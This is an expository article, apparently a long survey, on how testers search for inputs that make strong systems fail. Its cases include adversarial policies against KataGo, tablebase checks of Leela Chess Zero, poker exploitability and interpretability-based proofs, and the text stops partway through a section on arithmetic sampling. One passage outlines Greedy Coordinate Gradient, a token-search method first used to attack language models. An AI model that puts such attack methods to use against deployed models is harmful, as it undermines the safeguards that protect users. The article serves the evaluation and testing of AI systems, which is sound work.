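# Search methods for finding counterexamples in discrete domains where gradient attacks fail

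## What a counterexample search is, and why gradients help little on discrete inputs

A counterexample search is an organised attempt to find an input on which a computer system gives a wrong answer. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far above human level. The opponent beats KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. It wins by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody else had exploited this weakness since KataGo appeared in 2019.

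Strong systems are right on almost every ordinary input, so a tester has to search for the rare inputs that cause errors. This search is fairly easy with image classifiers, because the tester can use gradients to decide how to change the image. Gradients help much less in a discrete domain, where inputs are built from separate units, such as moves, digits, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read), with no valid inputs in between.

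Such failures also help people who study how neural networks compute, because many different internal procedures could produce the same win rate, and one well-chosen failure can rule some of them out. Go players know a general rule for when a group of connected stones is safe from capture, whatever its shape. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often a single move before the opponent captured a large ring-shaped group. So KataGo does not judge the safety of groups by the general rule. A missing concept explains this better than a glitch in one position, because a Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and beat strong programs with it unaided. The failure also helped the team decide where to look inside the network. When they compared a ring with a nearly identical position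 in which one stone broke the ring, a few channels at layer 26 responded very differently, and earlier layers showed no comparable gap.

### The parts of a search

The *target* is the system under test, which papers on games call the victim. What the target includes matters because a Go network playing without search and the same network playing with search are different targets with different weaknesses.

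A counterexample search covers a set of *valid inputs*, and a wrong answer outside that set is not a counterexample. Researchers disagree about which inputs are valid. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two pointless stones to positions from real Go games and looked for cases where the program then played a plainly bad move. They considered these positions valid because a person can play on from any legal position. Wang and colleagues objected that KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and that the added stones create a history in which KataGo seems to have just chosen a poor move. They argued that anyone able to force its moves could make it resign. Each argument is right for its own set of valid inputs. The added stones show that the network's judgement is fragile, but not that an opponent could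 exploit this to win a game.

A *counterexample* is a valid input on which the target's output can be shown to be wrong, and the *oracle* is whatever is used to show this. The clearest oracle is an exact solution. If a language model multiplies 48,213 by 907, its answer can be checked with a calculator, which gives 43,729,191. Small games such as noughts and crosses also have exact solutions, because a computer can work out the true value of every position.

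When no exact solution is available, a reference program may serve instead. A tester can run a fast new sorting routine beside a slow, trusted one, and if they disagree on a list, at least one is wrong, usually the new one. Lan and colleagues did this for Go, using their strongest agent as an "examiner" and giving it more time to calculate than the target. Because such a reference can share the target's blind spots, they also made the examiner consider the move it had judged best before the extra stones were added.

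In a game, the final result can serve as the oracle, so the tester doesn't have to judge single moves, but it doesn't show which move was the mistake. The result also depends on the scoring rules. Lan and colleagues dismissed an early win over KataGo because it relied on a computer scoring rule that counts dead stones left on the board, and KataGo had won under the scoring people normally use.

The last sort of oracle is a *consistency rule*, a relation that correct outputs must satisfy across related inputs. Software testers call it a metamorphic relation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form: if some relation P holds among the inputs, then a relation Q must hold among the true answers, even when nobody knows those answers. In chess, for example, the player to move has the same prospects if White and Black exchange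 their setups and the board is mirrored to match. Fluri and colleagues checked this on 400,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its two evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 0.07% of cases. Similarly, a compiled program should print the same thing after someone adds a line that never runs, and a model that gives different answers for 58 + 67 and 67 + 58 is wrong at least once. A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a target can be consistent and still mistaken. But a single violation proves an error, whereas proving that a target obeys a rule on every input is hard for most rules.

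*Access* means what the tester may see. With black-box access, the tester gets only final outputs, such as the move played. Gray-box access, which Wang and colleagues had, also lets the tester run the target's network on any input. White-box access adds the weights, so the tester can also compute gradients.

Finally, there is the *search budget*, the queries or computation the tester uses. In a game, a search without a budget can become meaningless, since a tester with unlimited computing could train a better player than the target and win without finding any particular flaw. For this reason, Wang and colleagues reported the computation they used for training, which was about 14% of KataGo's. Comparing two searches also requires a common unit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a few pixels of an image, counts forward passes, which are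 runs of the network from input to output. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, which the study counts as two forward passes.

### A gradient attack on an image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier turns the list into a score for each label, and an error function E turns the scores into one number that is high when the correct label scores poorly. A gradient attack then works as follows.

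1. Run the image through the network and compute E.
2. Run the calculation backwards, which yields for each of the 3,072 numbers a derivative: how fast E rises as that number rises.
3. Move every number by a tiny fixed amount, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any number that has left the range from 0 to 1 or strayed further from the original than the rules allow, commonly about 0.03.
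5. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

The attack works because many small changes add up. If the derivatives have an average size of 0.01 and each of the 3,072 numbers changes by 0.03, the predicted rise in E is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92, from a change that a person would hardly notice.

The prediction is reliable only because the step is small. Let x be the image, d the change and g the gradient. Then E(x + d) = E(x) + g·d + r, where |r| ≤ (λ/2)‖d‖², ‖d‖ is the length of the change, and λ bounds how quickly the gradient varies. Halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the bound on r to a quarter. So unless the gradient is zero, a short enough step in a direction where it predicts a gain will increase E.

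### Where the method fails on discrete inputs

A Go stone is either on the board or off it, so no smaller step is possible. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, and a prediction based on the gradient can be off by as much as λ/2, where λ bounds the curvature of the network's error. For example, suppose the error depends on one bit t, and follows E = 1 − 0.3t + 0.8t² between t = 0 and t = 1. The slope at t = 0 is −0.3, so the predicted error after the flip is 0.7, down from 1, but the flip raises it to 1.5.

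Pixel changes offer a way to measure this, because a pixel that may take any colour can make a jump comparable to a flipped bit. *Propose with the Gradient* compares the gradient's prediction for such a jump with the true change in the classifier's margin, which is how far the correct label is ahead. The correlation between the two was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine publicly benchmarked classifiers of small images, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five classifiers of larger photographs, where the size of the predicted effect therefore carried almost no information. The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for tokens or stones, but the cause is the same in all these domains, because the change is too big for a local slope to describe.

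A gradient can correctly predict the effect of each individual change to an input but still be wrong about the effect of two changes made together. Suppose the input is two bits, a and b, and the target's error is E = 1 − 0.2a − 0.2b + ab. The output counts as wrong when E exceeds 1.5. The tester starts at 00, where the derivative with respect to each bit is −0.2.

| Input | Error predicted from the gradient at 00 | True error |
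| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The gradient at 00 predicts the effect of each single flip exactly, and each flip lowers the error. Adding the two effects predicts that 11 is the safest of the four inputs, but it is the only counterexample. The prediction fails because of the term ab, which is zero unless both bits are 1 and whose derivatives at 00 are both zero.

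Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, looked for both failures in a real network that sorts scientific papers by subject, using each paper's words and the citations between papers. An attack on it adds or deletes ("flips") citation links. Starting from one paper at a time in CoraML, a dataset of 2,810 papers, they flipped randomly sampled links and compared the true change in error with the gradient's prediction. They also compared the effect of two flips made separately with the effect of both together. At each paper they found several cases where the gradient had the wrong direction and several where two flips reversed each other's effect, and both also appeared under a second error function. They conclude that these cases are not rare, but they give no percentage. They also sampled pairs of links that share a paper, where interaction is most likely, so the experiment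 shows that the failures occur throughout the graph but not how often.

They also compared complete attacks that try to change the label of one chosen paper. When the attacker could flip only one link, the leading gradient attack did better than their own gradient-free evolutionary search, but with two or more flips the evolutionary search did better. With up to ten flips allowed, the gradient attack failed on 16 papers and the evolutionary search on 2. One would expect this pattern if interactions between flips were the problem, since a single flip has nothing to interact with. The evolutionary search uses a great many forward passes, so some of its advantage might come from the amount of computation. However, in their tests on whole graphs, the gradient attack barely improved when they gave it more steps or more memory.

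Trying every pair of flips is no way out. CoraML has about 3.9 million possible links, which makes about 7.8 trillion pairs.

Another difficulty is that the points between two valid inputs have no meaning. A gradient attack on a graph lets each link take any value from 0 to 1, follows the gradient as if half a citation were possible, and rounds at the end. With language models, the equivalent is a blend of the vectors for two tokens, which generally does not match the vector of any token. The network returns a number at such points, but no training example fixed that number and no oracle can determine what it should be. The attack may still succeed. In the two-bit example, the derivative at (½, ½) is +0.3 for each bit, so an attack that began there would reach 11. But its success would depend on how the error varies between valid inputs, where nothing guarantees that the gradient is a useful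 guide.

Often the quantity of interest also has no useful derivative. A program either passes its test or crashes. A language model samples its next token at random from a discrete set. Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so gradient attacks replace it with a smooth substitute, which can be misleading. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that attacks using cross-entropy, the usual substitute, wasted flips on papers the network already misclassified.

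### Policy networks, value networks and lookahead

Game programs add another obstacle because they normally look ahead before choosing a move, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. KataGo and similar programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. A *policy network* gives every legal move a probability, and a *value network* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. In KataGo, these are two branches of one network. The program could also play the policy network's most probable move without searching.

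The procedure builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated visits. Each visit starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every position, it takes the move with the highest sum of the average value found so far beneath that move and a bonus of roughly c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. When a visit reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of visits, the program plays the move it visited most.

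Because of the bonus, this *lookahead* neglects moves that the policy underrates. After 50 visits, with c = 1, an untried move to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.007, while a move with probability 0.5 that has already had 20 visits has a bonus of 0.17. For this reason, KataGo had not found the winning move after 50 visits in one of Lan and colleagues' positions, though amateurs could see it. Lookahead does help, since enough visits would eventually find the best move in any position. Lan and colleagues' two pointless stones misled bare networks in over 90% of cases, and programs with 50 visits in over 58%.

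Lookahead nearly blocks gradient attacks because visit counts are whole numbers and the final move is the one with the highest count. A small change to the input doesn't affect the chosen move until one count overtakes another, and then the move changes abruptly.

### Letting the gradient propose

Despite many of these problems, a tester can still use gradients to suggest changes to the input. The tester can then run a forward pass to measure the true error and decide which changes to keep, so the suggestions only have to be better than random guesses.

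Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack language models, does this with tokens. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) lays out the steps. The method writes each token of the prompt as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that token's column, so one backward pass can compute a derivative for every possible replacement at every position. It shortlists the tokens with the most promising derivatives, builds a batch of candidate prompts that each swap one token, runs the network on all of them, and keeps the one with the best true score. Cardoso and colleagues wanted text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, not a wrong answer, but the search problem is the same. Their runs used a shortlist of 512 tokens and 32 candidates per round. They found that success depended heavily on the starting prompt and that parallel runs often ended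 at very different scores, as dead ends like the one at 00 would cause.

The pixel study shows how much the acceptance step matters. Its attack draws pixels at random, with a bias towards those the gradient favours, and keeps a change only if the true error improves. When the attack accepted every candidate instead, 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images survived. The study also gives a simplified calculation for an image of 1,024 pixels, in which the attacker can alter 20 pixels and needs 10 of the 50 that would help. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while random swaps with a check on each need about 300.

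The check also protects against a misleading gradient. Two of the classifiers had been trained on examples made by a gradient-following attack, and on them the gradient's ranking of pixels was reversed. An attack that followed the gradient left 75% to 84% of images unbroken, while random search, which ignored the gradient, left 35% and 61%. Running only the first attack would have made both classifiers seem much more robust than they are. The combined method matched random search on one classifier and beat it by 3.4 percentage points on the other, a gain the study only partly explains.

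So using the gradient to propose changes and the true error to accept them is probably enough when the tester can read the weights, the error comes fairly directly from the network's output, and some chain of small improvements leads to a failure. The pixel attack met all three conditions. The effect of swapping one altered pixel for another was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00, so that study encountered few of the interactions that Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on graphs, and even weaker evidence that it would work on Go.

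The method fails where those conditions don't hold. A company that serves its model over the internet gives the tester no gradient. For a program that passes or crashes, or a Go player with lookahead, the tester can get a gradient only by building a stand-in and relying on it. At 00 in the two-bit example, a careful search gets stuck because its acceptance rule rejects both single flips, each of which makes the error smaller. Flipping several bits at once would escape this, but there are many more combinations to try. With two bits there are only four inputs, so the tester can try them all.

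## Checking every input: exhaustive enumeration and exact solutions

If a search tries every input and finds no counterexample, none exists. Suppose a tester gives a program every pair of two-digit numbers to add and compares each answer with the true sum. If all 8,100 answers match, the program has no counterexample among those pairs. A search that skips even one pair can't establish this, since the program might fail on that pair.

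The proof holds only if the list of valid inputs is complete, the oracle is right about all of them, and the target always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its tokens may add two numbers correctly one time and wrongly the next. The tester has to fix those random choices before a single pass through the list can count as a proof.

### How many inputs there are

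The method runs the target once and queries the oracle once for every input. The chess counts below include the two kings and treat mirror images as one position.

| Set of inputs | Number | Time at a million checks per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113) | 12,769 | 0.01 seconds |
| Sums of two three-digit numbers | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| Chess positions with 3 pieces | about 368,000 | 0.4 seconds |
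| Chess positions with 4 pieces | about 125 million | 2 minutes |
| Chess positions with 5 pieces | about 26 billion | 7 hours |
| Chess positions with 7 pieces | more than 400 trillion | 13 years |
| Sums of two ten-digit numbers | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 million years |
| Arrangements of stones on a Go board | about 10¹⁷² | more than 10¹⁵⁸ years |

A Go board has 3³⁶¹ possible arrangements, because each of its 361 points is empty, black or white. Only about 1% of these are legal, but that still leaves far too many to check. There are also too many long sums to check, so people testing arithmetic have to sample them or construct difficult ones, for example with long chains of carries.

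A target that uses lookahead also runs far slower than a million checks per second. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that the strong version of KataGo took 64 seconds to run on 126 Go endgames with 100 visits each, or about half a second per position. At that speed, checking the four-piece chess positions would take two years.

### Building a tablebase backwards

For chess, the tester needs to know the right moves as well as the positions. The right moves can be found with an *endgame tablebase*, a database that records whether each position with a given set of pieces is won, lost or drawn for the player whose turn it is, assuming both sides play perfectly. Programmers build one by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards.

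1. List every legal position with the given pieces, and mark each checkmate as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move from it leads to a position marked lost, since the opponent then has to play on from there.
3. Mark a position as lost if it has legal moves and all of them lead to positions marked won.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds no new marks. Neither side can force a win from the positions that remain, so they are draws.

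A capture or a pawn's promotion leads to a position with different pieces, so the builders need to finish the tables for those pieces first. The pass on which a position is marked also shows how far it is from checkmate. Working backward saves a lot of work, because searching forward from each position separately would repeat the same continuations many times.

Chess and checkers programs used such tables long before neural networks played well. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the checkers program Chinook owed much of its strength to a database of eight-piece endings, and IBM's Deep Blue had the five-piece chess endings and some with six. Storage was the main limit for a long time. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) puts the proprietary seven-piece chess tables of the time at more than a hundred terabytes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later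 completed the first free seven-piece set, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Eight-piece tables are under construction, according to *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, slides from a University of Alberta talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues.

With an exact oracle, a tester can distinguish superhuman play from perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines superhuman play as beating people or strong programs, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move from every legal position. A program can be superhuman without being close to perfect. Husna and Müller give the example of Awari, a board game that Romein and Bal solved in 2002. The solution database showed that the two top programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

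### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

The most thorough comparison of this kind for a modern program comes from the Alberta group. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022), Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela Chess Zero on all non-trivial endings with three or four pieces. They kept every won or drawn position in which a bad move could change the result, which left 54,031 positions with three pieces and 20.6 million with four. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result, so a slower win did not count. They ran the program on a single thread to make the results repeatable.

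They used two versions of the network, a strong one and a weak one that had received only 60 rounds of training from random play. Without lookahead, the weak version made about 2.06 million mistakes in the four-piece endings and the strong version made 47,581. With 400 visits per move, these numbers fell to about 172,000 and 714.

Haque's (2021) master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the test to one five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). This ending has about 122 million legal positions, so Haque drew a random 1% of them. The sample contained 830,716 won or drawn positions where a mistake was possible. The table shows how often the strong network made a mistake in them.

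| Visits per move | 3 pieces, all positions | 4 pieces, all positions | 5 pieces, 1% sample of one ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lookahead | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The zeros in the three-piece column come from enumeration, so they nearly prove that this version of Leela plays those endings perfectly with 400 visits. The one gap is that the tests treated symmetric positions as one, while Leela may treat them differently, as Fluri and colleagues showed with mirrored positions. Haque and colleagues list checking symmetric positions as future work.

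The four-piece column shows how easily a partial search can miss mistakes. With 400 visits, mistakes occur in about one in 29,000 positions, so a tester who tried 10,000 positions at random would have had only a 29% chance of finding one. In the five-piece ending, sampling did find mistakes in about 230 positions (0.028% of the sample), which suggests about 23,000 in the whole ending. If the sample had contained none, that would not have proved that the other 99% of positions were free of mistakes.

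The table is a poor guide to how quickly play gets worse as pieces are added, because Haque chose the five-piece ending for its difficulty. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested a later version of Leela, without lookahead, on seven four-piece endings and on 1% samples of six five-piece endings. Their combined counts give an error rate of about 0.9% for four pieces and 1.7% for five, so it roughly doubled, whereas Haque's figures show an eightfold rise.

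That study also compared Leela with Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches differently and uses a much simpler network. Without lookahead, Leela made fewer mistakes in most four-piece endings and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. Stockfish was particularly weak with king, queen and rook against king and pawn. Black's only pawn was under attack in 87% of the won positions Stockfish misplayed in that ending, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues point out that human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn. A search of 400 visits greatly improved both programs' play in the four endings where it was tested.

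### Why lookahead sometimes fails

Haque and colleagues also used the complete lists of mistakes to see how errors varied with *decision depth*, which for a won position is the number of moves, counting both sides, until checkmate. The raw network made more errors at depths where few positions exist, whether the checkmate was near or far. One likely explanation is that the network was trained on fewer such positions. With 400 visits, mistakes remained only at greater depths, because lookahead can reach a nearby checkmate.

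In one four-piece position, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and a rook. Two of White's king moves win and a third only draws. The network gave the drawing move the highest probability, 0.32, and the highest value, 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The better of the two winning moves got 0.28 and 0.85. Lookahead had to overcome both errors by accumulating better evaluations from deeper positions. The drawing move kept the highest average value for the first 6,000 visits, and Leela switched to a winning move only after about 12,000.

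Lookahead can also replace a correct first choice with a wrong one. In a pawn race that White wins by pushing a pawn, the network gave the winning move the highest probability, but it valued the position after a king move that only draws slightly higher. Leela chose the king move with every budget up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits, lookahead reached positions in which both pawns had become queens and White was about to win. The network scored these above 0.99, and from 2,700 visits Leela played the winning move. In a five-piece position, the error lasted much longer. Leela chose correctly for the first 36 visits, then wrongly until the 80,187th.

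These cases arise because the policy's bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the average value eventually decides the move. If the value network misjudges every position that lookahead can reach, more visits reinforce the error until some of them search beyond those positions. Haque and colleagues found that deep enough lookahead eventually got past the error in the endings they analysed, so each error is a counterexample to Leela with a particular number of visits.

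### KataGo against an exact Go solver

Go has no endgame tablebases, because the board fills up as the game goes on. Late in a game, however, safe stones often divide the contested points into separate regions, and a move in one region does not affect the others. Husna and Müller used a solver that identifies the safe stones and territory, splits the rest of the board into these independent regions, and analyses each one completely. It then compares how much each available move would gain. If one move's gain dominates all the others, that move is optimal. If some gains cannot be ranked against each other, the solver searches among those moves. It can handle problems whose solutions run to more than 60 moves.

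The test positions came from a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each of its 22 problems, White is to play and can win by half a point. With its strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in 73.6% of them. Husna and Müller then had the solver play perfect games from computer-adapted versions of nine problems and kept the positions that arose. These positions are easier because fewer contested points remain and there are often several winning moves. KataGo found a winning move in 98.3% of them.

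One correct move is not enough to win, so they also played whole games. The slides describe 120 starting positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver won all 120 games as White against KataGo. KataGo, playing White against the solver, won 109 and lost 11. (The paper gives KataGo's lookahead in these games as 500 visits per move, the slides as 100.) Each of the 11 losses contains at least one provable mistake, since White could have won from the start. But the positions come from puzzles in which a single mistake can lose the game, so 11 losses in 120 games is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays ordinary endgames.

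More lookahead did not reliably help. As the budget doubled repeatedly from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one of the original problems, the only winning move is at K1. The policy network gave it a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. After more than 200,000 visits, KataGo was still choosing a losing move and estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34%, when the true figure was 100%. In another problem, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one.

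Husna and Müller trace many of the errors to long corridors of territory with similar values. The network has not learned the correct order in which to play them, and often picks a simple capture that is worth slightly less. Lookahead doesn't repair this, probably in part because KataGo treats the board as a whole and has to explore the many orders in which the players could move across the regions, while the solver works out each region once.

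The solver can also apply a stricter test, in which a move must have the largest gain as well as win. On 345 further positions where one move clearly had the largest gain, KataGo with 100 visits always kept the win but found that move only 73.8% of the time. The other moves still win, so they are not counterexamples, but they suggest that KataGo often wins these endgames without ranking the moves correctly. That may be why it fails when only one move wins.

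### Every way of playing against a fixed opponent

A tester can test whether any way of playing beats the target, instead of checking single moves. This is easiest when the target always makes the same move in the same position, because then only the opponent's choices need trying. Against such a program for noughts and crosses, there are at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 possible games when the program moves first and 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945 when it moves second. If it loses none of these games, at most 1,329 in total, nobody can beat it. If neither player's moves are fixed, there are 255,168 possible games.

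A strategy that does as well as possible against one fixed opponent is a *best response*. Best responses matter most in games with hidden information, such as poker. A good poker player has to bluff sometimes, so a single bet is rarely provably wrong, and the tester needs a measure of the whole strategy. The usual one is *exploitability*. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it for a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

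ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

Here σ is the strategy under test, b(σ) is the best response to it, u is what σ wins on average against that response, and v is the value of the game, or what σ's side would win on average if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each loses most to someone who always plays paper. That opponent wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player loses 0.25 per game on average, which is the strategy's exploitability. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces it to 0. In poker, the two players take turns in each seat, so v is 0 over a pair of games, and the exploitability is the average of what a best response wins in each seat.

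The exact calculation starts at the ends of all possible games and works back to the first move. At the target's decisions and the deals of the cards, it averages over what could happen. At the best responder's decisions, it picks the action with the highest average result. The best responder can't see the target's cards, so it has to choose a single action for all the situations that look the same to it, weighting each situation by the probability that the target would have played this way with those cards. The tester therefore needs the target's probabilities for every action with every possible hand, which a record of the target's games wouldn't supply.

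Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and checking them at three billion per second would take about ten years. Johanson and colleagues made four changes that reduced this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

- They went through a tree of public events, meaning the bets and shared cards that both players see, and handled all the private hands together at each point. This let them reuse the target's probabilities and made the calculation about 110 times faster.
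- At the end of a hand, they sorted the possible hands by strength. Each one then needs only the total probability of the weaker and stronger hands, with a correction for cards that both players would have to hold, so there is no need to compare every pair. This was 7.7 times faster.
- They treated hands that differ only in their suits as one wherever the suits make no difference, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the target plays all the equivalent hands alike, the same condition that the Leela tests left unchecked for mirror images.
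- They divided the work into 24,570 independent parts that could run at the same time.

The results showed that winning matches is a poor guide to worst-case weakness. Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability, a strategy's worst-case loss, in thousandths of a big blind (a fixed forced bet) per game. On this scale, a strong professional aims to win about 50, and a player who gives up every hand loses 750. Rockhopper, the top-ranked of the programs they tested from a 2010 computer poker competition, had an exploitability of 300. Two programs that did slightly worse than Rockhopper in direct matches had 135 and 141. The programs' designers had computed strategies for simplified versions of poker. As the calculation went on, the strategies kept improving in the simplified game, but after a while their exploitability in real poker slowly rose.

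Exact best responses are still useful for testing newer kinds of agent, as long as the game is small. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise game-playing programs, keeping those that scored well. They then computed the programs' exploitability in Liar's Dice and two simplified forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc. They defined exploitability as the amount each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep to the program's strategy, averaged over the players. In two-player zero-sum games, this equals Johanson and colleagues' average over the seats.

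The language model's lookahead procedure was less exploitable than a standard one in all three games, and it matched the standard one with a tenth to a twentieth of the simulated games. However, adding a step that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from their actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent who knows the program can mislead it through their choice of actions. The selection process never measured exploitability, so this increase did not count against the addition.

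These games are tiny compared with Go. Calculating the best response to a program that uses lookahead also requires running the program at every decision point in the game. For larger games, testers instead train an approximate best response, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

### Replacing cases with an argument

Sometimes a mathematical argument shows that testing a small set of inputs is enough to cover all of them. The classic example is the *sorting network*, a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare the values in these two places and swap them if they are in the wrong order". Testing one on every ordering of n different values takes n! runs. But according to the *zero-one principle*, a network that correctly sorts all 2ⁿ sequences of zeros and ones sorts every input correctly. For 16 places, that is 65,536 tests instead of about 21 trillion.

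The proof turns any failure into a failure on zeros and ones. Suppose that, for some input, the network outputs a larger value y before a smaller value x. Replace each input value with 0 if it is at most x, and with 1 otherwise. This never reverses the order of two values, so each comparison sends the new values along the same paths as the old ones. The network therefore outputs a 1 where y was and a 0 where x was, so the output is unsorted. For example, a faulty network on three places that compares the first two and then the last two turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. With x = 1, the input becomes 1, 1, 0 and the output becomes 1, 0, 1, which is also unsorted.

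The principle applies only because a sorting network does nothing but compare and swap. It doesn't cover a sorting program that treats the number 7 specially, or a neural network that has learned to sort. To get a similar principle for a neural network, the tester needs to know how the network works.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so they checked every one. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and the check took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

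The researchers then examined the weights and found that these networks give each number in the input a share of attention that grows about 3.4-fold for each step up in value, then copy the number with the largest share. Because the shares form a weighted average, an input that mixes several smaller numbers can't mislead the network more than the worst of those numbers would alone. So the network is right on the input 9, 4, 6, 5 if it is right on all the simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value, such as 9, 4, 4, 5 and 9, 6, 6, 5.

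This cut the work to about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The proof has to count an input as wrong whenever it can't show that the network is right, so it allows for up to about 787,000 counterexamples, while the average network had about 13,000. The proof limits how many counterexamples there can be, but it doesn't rule them out, as enumeration can.

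Shorter proofs were weaker still. The best of those that took about 2²¹ operations proved 70%, and others proved almost nothing. These shorter proofs use a simplified description of the network and assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The omitted parts are small, but assuming the worst about each one at every step can overestimate the combined error by orders of magnitude.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of how a network works by using them to prove guarantees about its accuracy. The networks were trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, which gives 14,400 possible inputs (120 × 120). A program builds the idealised network that an explanation describes and calculates the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others. The program then calculates a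 limit on how much the real network's margin could differ, and counts an input as correct only if the ideal margin exceeds that limit. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but never make it wrong. The paper's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, while two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The proof ran only three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs, so it was mainly useful for judging the explanations.

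Larger savings are possible for parts of a network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number, and bounds the error of one layer on all inputs at once, using computation that grows only linearly with the number of weights. The largest savings would come with big networks, where enumeration is impossible, but explanations of those networks are missing. Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer transformers that lack some standard components. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far written by hand.

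## Random sampling and constructed inputs in arithmetic

When there are too many inputs to check and no argument narrows them down enough, a tester can draw inputs at random. Random sampling needs only a way to generate valid inputs and an oracle to check the results. To justify its use, any other search method has to find counterexamples that random sampling would probably miss on the same budget.

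If a fraction p of the inputs are counterexamples, n independent random draws find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, about 1/p draws give a 63% chance and 3/p draws a 95% chance. A million draws will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one input in 100,000, but have only a 1% chance of exposing one that affects one in 100 million.

### A carry that random sums almost never contain

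Suppose an addition program loses any carry that must pass through eight or more columns. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 sum to 10 or more and generate a carry. Ten pairs sum to exactly 9, so the column passes on any carry it receives. The other 45 pairs sum to 8 or less, and an incoming carry stops there.

The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next eight is 0.45 × 0.1⁸, or 4.5 in a billion. In a 20-digit sum, such a carry can start in any of the 12 rightmost columns, which raises the chance to about 5.4 in 100 million. The chance of a carry that passes through at least k columns in such a sum is about (20 − k) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ.

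| Further columns the carry passes through | Chance in one random 20-digit sum | Expected number in a million sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 4 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 720 |
| At least 6 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 |
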